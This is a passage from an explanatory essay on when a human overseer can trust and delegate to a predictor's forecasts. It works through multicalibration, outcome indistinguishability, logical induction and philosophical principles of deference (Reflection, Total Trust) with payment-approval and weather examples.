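Limiting the class also makes the check practical. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes this restriction as crucial for efficient auditing, even when the tests use only the forecast. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) gives a way to learn a single predictor that passes every test in any finite collection, with an error that shrinks at a nearly optimal rate as data accumulate. Earlier methods of this kind could produce a predictor that chooses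 its forecasts partly at random, whereas the new method's predictor always gives the same forecast for the same case.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent a kind of unfairness that calibration alone allows. In its example, a lender's model gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a mortgage. If that number matches the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated, but members who could easily repay still lose out.

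Their remedy starts with a collection of groups that can each be identified from people's data by a limited calculation, such as checking four attributes or following a small decision tree. The groups can overlap and need not correspond to race, sex or any other familiar category. A predictor is multicalibrated if, within each group, about 70% of the people with a forecast of 70% repay, and likewise for every other forecast. The formal definition allows a small tolerance and exempts a small fraction of each group.

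An algorithm can build such a predictor by repeatedly searching for a group and a forecast value where the outcomes don't match the forecast, then correcting those forecasts. The earlier predictor gave all 1,000 payments a 97% chance of approval, although the manager would approve only 60% of the 50 payments to recently changed accounts. Lowering those 50 forecasts to 60% reduces the mean squared error over all 1,000 payments by 0.05 × 0.37², or about 0.007. Each correction similarly reduces the error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process eventually ends.

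Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor can be limited to the complexity of the calculations that define the groups multiplied by 1/(α⁴γ), up to a constant, where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. This factor grows as the tolerance shrinks, and is 200,000 for a tolerance of 10 percentage points and a smallest group of 5%. They also show how to convert any existing predictor into a multicalibrated one without making it less accurate overall.

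The guarantee doesn't cover groups outside the collection. If no calculation in the class can pick out the community's creditworthy members, the model can still give them the same low forecast as their neighbours. It also doesn't cover groups that someone can define only afterwards. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain in a city on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The mayor could complain that the forecasts were far too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have known in advance which days those would be.

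### Outcome indistinguishability

A related approach tests whether outcomes generated from the predictor's forecasts can be told apart from real ones. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a medical board audits a program that forecasts patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patient files that each include an outcome. In one version, the outcomes are real. In the other, a computer generates them from the forecasts, so that a patient with a 70% forecast survives with probability 70%. A test reads a file and outputs 1 or 0. The predictor passes if, for every test in a given class, the probability of a 1 differs by no more than ε between the two versions.

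We can try this on the payment predictor with a test that outputs 1 if the account has recently changed and the manager approved the payment. In the real records, the test outputs 1 for 30 of 1,000 payments, or 3%. In the simulated records, it outputs 1 for 97% of the 50 payments to changed accounts, or 4.85% of all payments. The gap is 1.85 percentage points, so the predictor passes if the tolerance is 2 points, even though its forecasts for payments to changed accounts are 37 points too high. The gap is the error within the group multiplied by the group's share of all payments, so the tolerance must be very small if the overseer cares about rare cases.

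Dwork and colleagues define four levels of scrutiny by how much access the board has to the predictor:

1. It sees only the files and outcomes.
2. It also sees the forecast for each patient in the files.
3. It can also request forecasts for any other patients, including hypothetical ones.
4. It can read the program's code.

They show that passing is closely equivalent to multiaccuracy when the board has no access to the forecasts, and to multicalibration when it sees each one. Multicalibration is therefore the relevant condition for an overseer who reads a prediction before deciding whether to override it.

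Passing is much harder if the board can query the program. When the board sees only the forecasts in the files, a predictor 1/ε² times as complex as the tests is enough, up to a constant factor. When it can also ask about other patients, the predictor given by the best general construction can be exponentially larger in 1/ε². The paper proves that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks. It concludes that auditors of risk-scoring programs used in courts should at least be able to query them. An overseer may therefore find no predictable errors in the forecasts she receives but discover some when she tries made-up cases.

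Even a predictor that passes at the strictest level may be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues say that their methods can produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection would expose. Christiano and colleagues found a small example when estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products of its entries. Their estimator's errors were uncorrelated with three simple predictors, but it gave negative estimates for some matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents must be positive.

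### Finding errors without knowing the answers

An overseer might try to predict the size of an error instead of its direction. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. A forecast that gives a yes-or-no outcome probability p implies an expected squared error of p(1 − p), so a 97% forecast implies about 0.03. For the 50 payments to changed accounts, the actual average is about 0.38. A manager who knows about those accounts can therefore predict the size of the model's errors much better than someone who relies on its forecasts alone.

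The paper proves that these two abilities go together. Anyone who can predict the errors better than the forecast implies has found a failure of multicalibration, and a suitable failure can be used to predict them better. In its experiments, models with larger multicalibration errors left more room for improving these predictions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to models that decline to answer some cases, and links how well they choose those cases to how well they can forecast their own mistakes.

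The method cannot show whether a forecast of 50% was reasonable, because the squared error it predicts is 0.25 whether the outcome is yes or no. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several measures of error that are uninformative at different forecasts.

A predictor whose errors we cannot detect need not be more capable than we are. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that any process with yes-or-no outcomes has a relatively small simulator whose outcomes even much larger tests cannot reliably distinguish from real ones. The tests can be larger than the simulator by any fixed polynomial and still distinguish real from simulated outcomes by no more than a chosen margin. Simulators from earlier results fooled only tests smaller than themselves. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) develops the idea further.

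Most of this theory concerns yes-or-no outcomes, but an overseer's judgement may be a budget or a written decision. *Defensive Generation* (2026) builds on attempts to extend indistinguishability to richer outcomes and to forecasts made in sequence.

### Logical induction

Logical induction uses traders instead of a fixed set of tests. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) for questions that calculation could settle but has not yet, such as whether a distant digit of π is 7. They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement pays $1 if it is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 50 cents on a given day represents a 50% probability. Meanwhile, a slow process of proof reveals which statements are theorems.

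A trader is any trading strategy whose calculation each day takes time at most polynomial in the number of days so far. Its trades can depend on all prices up to and including today's, as in condition (c). A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unlimited. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and so exploits the market. A market that satisfies the criterion therefore cannot keep the price at 50 cents forever.

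Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion and prove that many good properties follow. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the algorithm's probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%. If the algorithm keeps assigning probabilities near 80% to statements, and the proportion of those statements that are true converges, that proportion converges to 80%. More generally, when such proportions converge, no efficient method can find a lasting bias in the probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical induction for an agent that must judge whether another program will cooperate before the agent can prove the answer.

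This guarantee holds only in the limit. If the market corrects the price of "1 + 1 = 2" to $1 on day 1,000, the trader's profit stops at about $500. Because that profit is bounded, the trader has not exploited the market, and the market can meet the criterion despite 999 days of an obvious error. An overseer also cannot just wait for the errors to end, since Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which its price will stay close to $1. They describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. A finite set of tests with a known tolerance is more useful to an overseer who has to decide this week whether to adopt a forecast.

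### Two groups with the same forecast

A predictor can satisfy (c) for an overseer and still be poor. Suppose a company has 1,000 disputed invoices in two groups of 500. After careful study, the finance manager would approve 80% of one group and 20% of the other. The predictor gives every invoice a 50% chance of approval, and the manager cannot tell the groups apart.

She would approve 500 of the 1,000 invoices, so the forecasts are calibrated. Nothing she knows about an invoice, including its forecast, gives her a reason to expect a chance higher or lower than 50%. Condition (c) holds for her, the predictor is efficient relative to her, and 50% is her best estimate. But if the system has to approve or refuse each invoice on this basis, about 500 of its decisions will differ from her considered judgement, whatever it does.

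A clerk who recognises the suppliers can tell which group each invoice belongs to. If the clerk approved every invoice in the first group and refused every invoice in the second, the clerk would disagree with the manager's considered judgement only 200 times. The clerk can predict that the forecasts will be 30 points too low on average in the first group and 30 points too high in the second. The clerk would have to discover this by comparing approval rates, since every 50% forecast has the same squared error.

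Dwork and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which half of the outcomes are certain to be yes and half certain to be no, but no efficient calculation can tell which are which. A forecast of 50% for every outcome is then the best anyone with realistic computing power can do. The manager cannot tell from her position whether she is in that situation or whether a colleague could sort the invoices at a glance.

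Extra information can let someone anticipate a predictor's errors even if the predictor has used its own data perfectly. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a model that screens X-rays, trained on data from many hospitals. A hospital with far less computing power may find predictable errors in the model's forecasts because it has the patients' medical histories and the doctors' observations as well.

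## Reflection principles and trust in experts

Long before anyone proposed replacing human review with a model's predictions, philosophers asked how a person's probabilities should respond to those of an expert, such as a weather forecaster or a doctor. This question is closely related to condition (c). The simplest answer is Reflection, the principle that someone who learns an expert's probability for a claim should adopt that probability.

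### Adopting an expert's probability

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes how he defers to his local weather forecaster. If he learns that her probability for rain is 60%, his own becomes 60%, and he does the same for any other claim about the weather. Borrowing a term from Gaifman's *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, he says that he treats her as an expert. If M is the expert's probability for a claim q, Reflection is

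Pr(q | M = x) = x

for every value of x, where Pr stands for the listener's probability.

You can defer to an objective chance as you would to an expert, for example to a radioactive atom's chance of decaying within a year. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, introduces the idea with questions about a coin. If you are sure that its chance of landing heads at noon is 50%, you should be 50% confident of heads. Lewis argues that this holds even if you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided you remain sure that the chance is 50%, because the earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance. But if a reliable witness tells you after noon that the coin landed heads, you should be nearly certain that it did.

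Lewis calls the record of earlier tosses admissible evidence and the witness's report inadmissible. His Principal Principle applies to anyone who starts with reasonable beliefs and has only admissible evidence:

Pr(q | the chance of q is x, and any admissible evidence) = x

Someone who is unsure of the chance should average over the possibilities. In Lewis's example, a person is 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35% and 51% confident that it is 80%, so they should be about 62% confident of heads.

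The same distinction applies to a predictor's forecast. If the forecast already reflects a supplier's long record, the finance manager should not count that record again. But if she recognises an account number from a fraud that was not in the predictor's data, her knowledge is like the witness's report. Condition (c) holds only if everything she knows is admissible in this sense.

### More information or better judgement

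The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes experts who have more information than the listener from experts who are better at weighing information. Elga makes a similar distinction with his example of a forecaster. If she is drunk, the listener should not rely on her judgement, even if her data is excellent. If she is sober but lacks a fact that the listener knows, the listener can rely on her judgement but not on her information.

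Suppose Elga has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he shouldn't ignore it either. His probability should be what hers would be if someone told her about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom he treats in this way a guru. If the adviser's probabilities are ρ and the listener's extra information is I, then

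Pr(q | the adviser has ρ) = ρ(q | I)

For example, a predictor gives a 97% chance that a new bank account really belongs to the supplier. The manager phones the supplier's office, and a clerk denies that the details have changed. Suppose clerks wrongly deny a genuine change 1% of the time and correctly deny a false one 90% of the time. A predictor that took the call into account would lower its forecast to

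(0.97 × 0.01) / (0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.90) ≈ 26%

If the original forecast had been 50%, the call would have lowered it to about 1%. The manager has good reason to override the 97% forecast, but it should still greatly affect what she believes.

A payment predictor is usually a mixture of Hall's two kinds. It may have learned from far more invoices than the manager has seen, and it may weigh their common features more consistently than she does. But it has no information about the phone call unless somebody records it, so for an individual invoice she should often treat it as a guru at most. She may be able to do this literally, by adding the call to the model's input and running it again, but that helps only if the model handles such information well. If it accepts only an amount and a supplier's name, she has to do the calculation herself.

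Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. He would believe his forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she were confident it would rain eggplants, he would conclude she was crazy. He adds that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people can be wrong about who is a good adviser.

Such doubts can justify a partial adjustment. In the earlier example, the manager's first guess was 60% and the predictor's forecast was 90%. Suppose she is 80% sure that the predictor deserves full deference and would otherwise keep her own guess. If the forecast doesn't change her opinion of the predictor, her new probability should be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, or 84%. A very strange forecast, such as one that it will rain eggplants, would lower her opinion of the predictor, so she would move much less towards it.

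### Experts who doubt themselves

Reflection has a further problem when experts are unsure of their own expertise. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such experts modest.

Suppose Alice wants to follow whichever of her colleagues Bob and Carol is the better forecaster, and calls that person the expert. Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that he is the expert and a 20% chance that Carol is. Alice tries to apply Reflection to every question, including who the expert is. Supposing that Bob is the expert, she should adopt his probabilities, so she should be 80% confident that he is the expert. But under that supposition she should also be 100% confident that he is, which contradicts the 80%.

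The same contradiction arises with any modest expert, so Alice can follow Reflection on every question only if she is certain that the expert, whoever it is, is not modest. This restriction is odd, since she might reasonably think better of an adviser who admits to being fallible.

Chances can be modest too. Ismael, in *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*, recounts that Lewis noticed in 1980 that many accounts of chance seem to contradict his Principal Principle. For a crude example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is the proportion of heads among all the tosses it will ever have, and it will be tossed exactly twice. If the chance is 50%, the coin must land heads exactly once, so two heads are impossible. But two independent tosses with a 50% chance of heads have a 25% chance of both landing heads. The principle would therefore require someone who knew that the chance was 50% to give this impossible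 outcome a probability of 25%.

This problem can arise with a general-purpose model that estimates how reliable it is or whether another model is better. It doesn't arise with a predictor that only forecasts decisions about payments, because such a predictor gives no probabilities about its own expertise.

### New Reflection and the anti-expert

One repair is to adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. This is New Reflection:

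Pr(q | the expert has ρ) = ρ(q | the expert has ρ)

If Bob learned that he was the expert, he would raise his probability from 80% to 100%, which is the probability Alice needs. In the coin example, the 25% chance of two heads falls to zero once we account for the chance being 50%. New Reflection treats the expert much as Elga treats a guru, where the extra information is the expert's identity.

According to Ismael, work by Thau and Hall had persuaded Lewis by 1994 that the contradiction could be resolved, though no solution ever satisfied him completely. Many philosophers regarded having to change the Principal Principle as a serious drawback for accounts of chance like Lewis's. Hall (2004) argues in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* that they were wrong.

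Dorst and colleagues accept that deference requires New Reflection but show that it isn't enough. In their example, there are two possibilities, and the expert gives whichever is true a probability of only 20%. To illustrate, suppose the expert is whichever of Bob and Carol is the better forecaster. Each is 80% sure that it's the other, and Alice thinks they are equally likely to be the expert. If Bob is the expert, he would become certain of this on learning it, and Alice is also certain of it when she supposes it. The same is true of Carol, so Alice satisfies New Reflection.

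But Alice would be foolish to let the expert bet for her. Suppose she must bet €1 at even odds on whether Bob or Carol is the better forecaster. Whichever of them is better thinks the other probably is, so the expert would bet on the wrong person and Alice would lose €1. If she tossed a coin instead, she would break even on average. On this question the expert is an anti-expert, someone whose opinions are reliably on the wrong side.

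New Reflection does not rule out this case because it concerns only the probabilities the expert would have after learning who the expert is. It puts almost no limits on the probabilities the expert has now. An automated system acts on the forecasts its predictor actually gives, so its overseer needs a principle about those forecasts.

The anti-expert is also a problem for the argument for adopting predictions. If Bob is better, the expert gives that a probability of 20%, and if he isn't, 80%. Alice thinks the two cases are equally likely, so she expects the expert's probability to be 50% on average, the same as hers. She therefore expects the expert's errors to average zero, and she can't predict their direction before hearing the forecast. Conditions (a) and (b) both hold, even though she should never follow this predictor.

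### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of your own. They compare it to giving someone power of attorney. You have to decide whether to delegate before hearing what the expert thinks. If you delegate, you get the outcome of whichever option has the highest expected value according to the expert's probabilities.

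They show that this preference is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. Let X be any quantity, M the expert's estimate of it and t any threshold. Then

E[X | M ≥ t] ≥ t

where E is the listener's average. If she learns only that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own estimate should be at least t. When this holds for every quantity, the corresponding rule for "at most t" follows. A yes-or-no claim counts as a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the principle covers probabilities too.

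Total Trust avoids the contradiction because it doesn't require Alice's probability to equal the expert's. If she learns that the expert gives at least an 80% probability to Bob being the expert, she can become 100% sure that Bob is the expert, since 100% is at least 80%.

Another of the paper's examples has two possibilities, to which the expert gives 90% if the first is true and 80% if the second is true. Suppose that Bob is 90% sure that he is the better forecaster and Carol is 80% sure that she is, while Alice remains at 50%. The probability that the expert gives to Bob is therefore 90% if he is better and 20% if Carol is. Reflection fails, because on hearing "90%" Alice can infer that Bob is the expert and become certain. But Total Trust holds:

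- If she learns that the expert gives Bob at least 90%, she moves to 100%.
- If she learns that the expert gives Bob at least 20%, she learns nothing new and stays at 50%.
- If she learns that the expert gives Bob at most 20%, she moves to 0%.

The same is true of any other quantity that depends only on who is better. Whichever possibility is true, the expert gives it more weight than Alice does, so the expert's estimate is always at least as close to the true value as hers.

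Suppose someone offers Alice a bet that wins €100 if Bob is better and loses €300 if Carol is. By her own probabilities the bet loses €100 on average, so she would refuse it and gain nothing. If Bob is the expert, his probabilities give the bet an expected value of €60, so delegating means accepting it and winning €100. If Carol is the expert, Carol's probabilities give it an expected value of −€220, so delegating means refusing it. Before she knows which is better, Alice therefore expects to gain €50 by delegating.

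If the possible loss were €1,000, even Bob's probabilities would favour refusing, since 0.9 × €100 − 0.1 × €1,000 = −€10. Delegating would earn Alice nothing, the same as deciding alone. But if she could hear Bob's probability first, she would know when the bet was safe and would again expect to gain €50. Total Trust makes delegation at least as good as deciding alone, but not necessarily as good as deciding after hearing the expert.

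### Why the principle covers every quantity

Whenever Total Trust fails, there is some decision that the listener would rather make herself. Suppose an expert never estimates a prize at between €99 and €100, and that when the estimate is at least €100, the listener expects the prize to be worth only €90. If she lets the expert choose between the prize and €99 in cash, the expert will take the prize whenever the estimate is at least €100, which gives her €90 on average in those cases. She would do better by always taking the cash. The converse, that Total Trust makes delegation acceptable for every decision, is harder to prove.

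A weaker principle might apply the thresholds only to the probabilities of claims, including conditional probabilities such as the chance of fraud given that the bank details have changed. Dorst had earlier conjectured that this would be enough, but he and his colleagues found a counterexample by computer. It has three possibilities, and the expert's probabilities depend on which is true:

| | First possibility | Second possibility | Third possibility |
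|---|---|---|---|
| Listener's probabilities | 17% | 56% | 27% |
| Expert's probabilities if the first is true | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Expert's probabilities if the second is true | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Expert's probabilities if the third is true | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Payoff of a bet | +29 | −3 | −13 |

The listener passes every threshold test for claims. But whichever possibility is true, the expert expects the bet to gain (6.9, 0.3 or 0.6), while the listener expects it to lose 0.26, so she would prefer not to delegate this decision. An overseer who trusts a model's probabilities therefore can't assume she should also trust the decisions it would base on them.

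The paper also gives a test for whether a group of possible experts can deserve Total Trust. Each possible expert's probabilities must be a weighted average of what they would believe on learning that they were the expert and what the other possible experts believe now. The listener's probabilities must in turn be an average of the possible experts' probabilities. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that he is the expert and Carol is 80% sure that she is. Bob passes because his 90% is a weighted average of the 100% he would have on learning that he was the expert and the 20% Carol gives him now (0.875 × 100% + 0.125 × 20% = 90%). Carol also passes, and Alice's 50% for Bob lies between Bob's 90% and Carol's 20%. In the anti-expert example, Bob fails because he gives himself only 20%, while any average of 100% and Carol's 80% is at least 80%.

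### Total Trust and accuracy

Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. They call a measure reasonable if anyone who wants a good score should report their honest estimate, as is the case with squared error. In the example where Bob and Carol are each confident in themselves, Alice's squared error is always 0.25, while the expert's is 0.01 if Bob is better and 0.04 if Carol is.

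*Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* had already established a similar equivalence for trust about a particular question. Its Trust Principle entails the version of New Reflection that applies to chance, but not the other way round.

The word "every" is essential, because doing better on one measure is not enough. This example adapts another from Dorst and colleagues. Suppose 20 of 100 payments are fraudulent. A predictor gives each fraudulent payment a 100% chance of fraud and each genuine one a 40% chance. Its mean squared error is 0.128. A manager who can't tell the payments apart and gives each a 20% chance has a mean squared error of 0.16, so the predictor is more accurate by this measure.

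Now suppose that blocking a fraudulent payment saves €70 and blocking a genuine one costs €30, so blocking is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 30%. Acting on the predictor's probabilities would mean blocking all 100 payments, for a net loss of €1,000. The manager would block none and lose nothing. Total Trust fails at a threshold of 40% because the forecast is always at least 40%, so learning this leaves her estimate at 20%.

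The forecasts are still very informative. A manager who knew how the predictor behaved would block only the payments with a forecast of 100% and save €1,400. A predictor's lower average error can therefore be a good enough reason to study its forecasts but not to let it act on them.

These theorems make two assumptions that matter for oversight: that there are only finitely many possibilities, and that the expert's probabilities are used to serve the listener's own preferences. In the payment example, the costs of €70 and €30 are the manager's. The results give her no reason to delegate to a system that makes excellent forecasts but weighs the costs differently or pursues some other goal.

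### Trust about one question

Most experts deserve trust only on some questions. A weather forecaster may be excellent at predicting rain and have nothing useful to say about share prices. When trust is local in this way, Reflection and Total Trust can differ even if the expert has no doubts about her own expertise.

Suppose a forecaster always gives rain a chance of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%, and a listener expects her next 120 forecasts to turn out like this:

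| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Proportion rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| 0% | 14 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 48 of the 120 days, so before hearing a forecast the listener gives rain a 40% chance. On hearing "75%", the listener should raise that to 70%, so Reflection fails. But if the listener learns only that the forecast is at least 75%, the chance of rain is 27 in 36, or 75%. If the listener learns only that the forecast is at most 25%, the chance is 21 in 84, or 25%. The condition for total trust also holds at the other thresholds, so the listener totally trusts the forecaster about rain.

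Consider a daily bet that wins €28 if it rains and loses €72 if it doesn't, which is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 72%. Over the 120 days, the listener has three options:

- **Decide without the forecasts.** The chance of rain is always 40%, so the listener never bets and ends with €0.
- **Delegate to the forecaster.** Her probabilities favour betting on the 36 days with a forecast of 75% or 100%. The listener loses €60 on the first group and wins €168 on the second, for a total of €108.
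- **Hear each forecast and then decide.** The listener treats "75%" as 70%, bets only on the six days with a forecast of 100%, and wins €168.

The listener is right to delegate any bet on rain if the only alternative is to decide without the forecasts. For instance, if a bet breaks even at a probability between 40% and 75%, the listener alone would refuse it, while the forecaster's probabilities favour taking it on 36 days, and the chance of rain on those days averages 75%. But someone who can hear the forecasts and knows how to correct them can do better than by delegating.

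Dorst and colleagues prove that, for a single quantity, total trust in an expert is equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate about it on every reasonable measure. They conjecture, but do not prove, that trusting an expert about any limited set of questions is likewise equivalent to preferring to let the expert make every decision that depends only on the answers to those questions.

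### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers of testimony disagree about what a listener should do with their own reasons once an authority has given an opinion. On Linda Zagzebski's pre-emption view, the fact that an authority believes something replaces the listener's other reasons for or against it. Jennifer Lackey and others defend the total-evidence view, on which the authority's opinion is one more reason to weigh, though perhaps a very strong one. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies this debate to AI systems.

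The main argument for pre-emption is that if the authority has a better track record than you, mixing in your own reasons may only make you less accurate. But in the rain example, the listener can still improve on the forecaster's 75% forecasts by lowering them to 70%, even though the forecaster's record is good enough for the listener to delegate. So an authority's better record does not establish that your other information is worthless. Establishing that would require Reflection.

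Pre-emption has a better practical defence, because people may make the wrong corrections. Suppose the bet wins €35 or loses €65, so it is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 65%. A listener who lowers each 75% forecast to 60% will refuse the bet on those 30 days and miss the €150 they would have gained by adopting the forecasts unchanged.

Lange argues that three familiar objections to pre-emption are more serious for AI. First, an authority may not have considered everything the user knows, but an impressive system can lead people to assume that it has. Second, people can become trapped in a community that trusts bad authorities, and AI systems may show fewer signs of failure, such as hesitation or visibly poor reasoning. Third, someone who sets aside their own reasons and accepts an opaque system's answer may get no reasons in return. These are claims about how people are likely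 to use AI, and Lange supports them with arguments rather than experiments.

Lange's own proposal is a total-evidence view with a strong default. A user should defer to a system that has established its authority, but withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four circumstances:

- The question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
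- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The fourth is close to Lewis's inadmissible evidence. When none of the four applies, the user defers, so Lange's view leads to the same belief as pre-emption. The practical difference is that Lange's view requires the user to keep checking whether any of the four applies.

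Lange thinks this would help experts keep their skills and gives a reason for human control that doesn't depend on moral or political values. But this works only if people notice the warning signs, and most of Anthropic's testers missed a plainly dangerous command. Lange accepts that the standard is demanding and that few current systems easily meet it. The closest examples are narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question unusual results.

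### What adopting the predictions requires

For a predictor of the truth X, condition (c) is Reflection applied to someone who also has the background knowledge K. Total Trust is weaker than Reflection, but zero average error, which is condition (a), neither implies it nor follows from it:

| Predictor | Do its errors average zero? | Does Reflection hold? | Does Total Trust hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
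| Anti-expert, who gives the truth 20% | Yes | No | No |
| Expert who gives the truth 90% or 80% | No | No | Yes |
| Rain forecaster, on rain | No | No | Yes |
| Noisy repair estimate M | Yes | No | No |
| The same estimate halved, M/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same estimate quartered, M/4 | Yes | No | Yes |

In the second row, Alice's probability for Bob is 50% and the expert's averages 55%, so she expects the expert's to be 5 points too high. She also knows that the expert will give too little weight to whichever possibility is true. Although she can anticipate these errors, she should still prefer to delegate. Delegation therefore doesn't require premise 1 of the reconstructed argument, that the overseer cannot predict the direction of the errors. The anti-expert example shows that premise 1 is also insufficient if it means only that the overseer can't predict the direction before seeing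 the forecast.

Total Trust also fails in the noisy repair estimate, a less contrived example. There, X is the difference between the fair price and €500, in hundreds of euros, and the best estimate of X is M/2. If the manager learns only that M is at least 1, her estimate of X is about 0.92, but Total Trust requires it to be at least 1.

Suppose a repair firm can either accept €600 for a job or let an assessor award the fair price. A system that acts on the model's estimates would choose the assessor whenever the estimate was at least €600, about 24% of the time. In those cases, the fair price would average about €592, so the firm would do better always accepting €600. The "at least" condition holds at thresholds up to about €587 and fails above that, because the highest estimates are the most inflated.

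Quartering the estimates makes them too cautious instead. If the model reports M/4 and the report is €550, the manager's best estimate is €600, so Reflection fails. Total Trust still holds, because the fair price is on average even higher than a report above €500 and even lower than a report below €500. The mean squared error is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for M/2 and 1 for ignoring the model. The manager would rather delegate to this model than guess, though she could improve its reports if she read them.

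The principle an overseer needs depends on whether anyone reads the forecasts before the system acts. In Christiano's counterfactual loop, people almost never do. If the system is a predictor of the truth, the overseer then needs Total Trust in it on the decisions it will make. She can tolerate some errors that she could have corrected. A reviewer who reads each forecast before approving it needs Reflection to justify adopting it unchanged.

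Total Trust compares the predictor only with what the overseer already believes. Alice may be right to prefer the expert's probabilities to her own 50%, but if she could look up both colleagues' past forecasts in five minutes, she might do better than either. Whether that is worth doing depends on the stakes and on how likely it is to change her decision.

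## Deferring to a prediction of one's own later judgement

Elga defers to his weather forecaster's opinion about the weather, whereas an overseer who adopts a predicted judgement relies on a forecast of what she herself would conclude with more time and help. She has to trust both that the prediction M matches that judgement J and that J is a good guide to the truth X.

### Two acts of trust

Suppose the payment predictor matches the finance manager's considered judgement on 95% of invoices, and her considered judgement is right on 80%. Every decision is either "approve" or "refuse". If the two kinds of error are independent, the prediction is right on

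0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%

of invoices. The second term covers the 1% where the predictor misjudges her, she would have been wrong, and the system reaches the correct answer by luck.

The errors may not be independent. If q is the share of invoices on which both errors occur, the prediction is right on 75% + 2q of all invoices, and q can be anything from 0 to 5%.

| Where the predictor misjudges her | q | How often M is right |
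|---|---|---|
| Only on invoices she would get right | 0% | 75% |
| Equally often on both kinds | 1% | 77% |
| Only on invoices she would get wrong | 5% | 85% |

A perfect predictor of her judgement would be right 80% of the time, and this imperfect one could be right more or less often. It would be worse if, for example, she detects forged letterheads and the model doesn't. It would be better if she has a grudge against one supplier and refuses its valid invoices, while the model, which was trained partly on her colleagues' decisions, predicts that she will approve them. Comparing M with J on a sample of invoices gives the same 95% in both cases, so someone also has to find out the correct answers to tell them apart.

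When there are many possible answers, as when the manager sets a budget, two errors will rarely cancel exactly if both occur. The figure for the independent case is therefore close to 76%.

When the judgements are probabilities, two conditions are together enough to justify adopting M:

- E[J | K, M] = M: given what she knows and the forecast, she expects her later judgement to equal the forecast.
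- E[X | K, M, J] = J: given all that and her later judgement, she expects the truth to equal her later judgement.

Averaging the second condition over the values J might take gives E[X | K, M] = E[J | K, M], which equals M by the first condition, and this gives condition (c). The second condition includes M because the manager might be right about 90% of all the invoices on which she ends up 90% sure, but less often about those on which the model also forecasts 90%, perhaps because a well-made forgery raises both her confidence and the model's forecast.

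### Reflection for future selves

The second condition asks the manager to treat her later self as an expert. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed this as a general requirement in his 1984 article "Belief and the Will", and it was he who named it Reflection. If Pr₀ is a person's probability now and Pr₁ is their probability at some later time, then

Pr₀(A | Pr₁(A) = r) = r

Her probability now should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 90% or 30% sure tomorrow that an account is genuine, she should be 60% sure today.

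Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives the bets in general form, and they are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that she will be 90% sure tomorrow that the account is genuine. On the supposition that this happens, she is only 60% sure today. A bookmaker offers her three trades:

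1. Today he buys a ticket from her for €60 that pays €100 if the account is genuine. The sale is cancelled unless she is 90% sure tomorrow.
2. Today he bets her €15 at even odds that she won't be 90% sure tomorrow.
3. Tomorrow, if she is 90% sure, he sells the ticket back to her for €90.

If she becomes 90% sure, she loses €30 on the ticket and wins €15 on the side bet. If she doesn't, she loses the side bet. She is €15 worse off either way, although she considered every trade fair when she made it.

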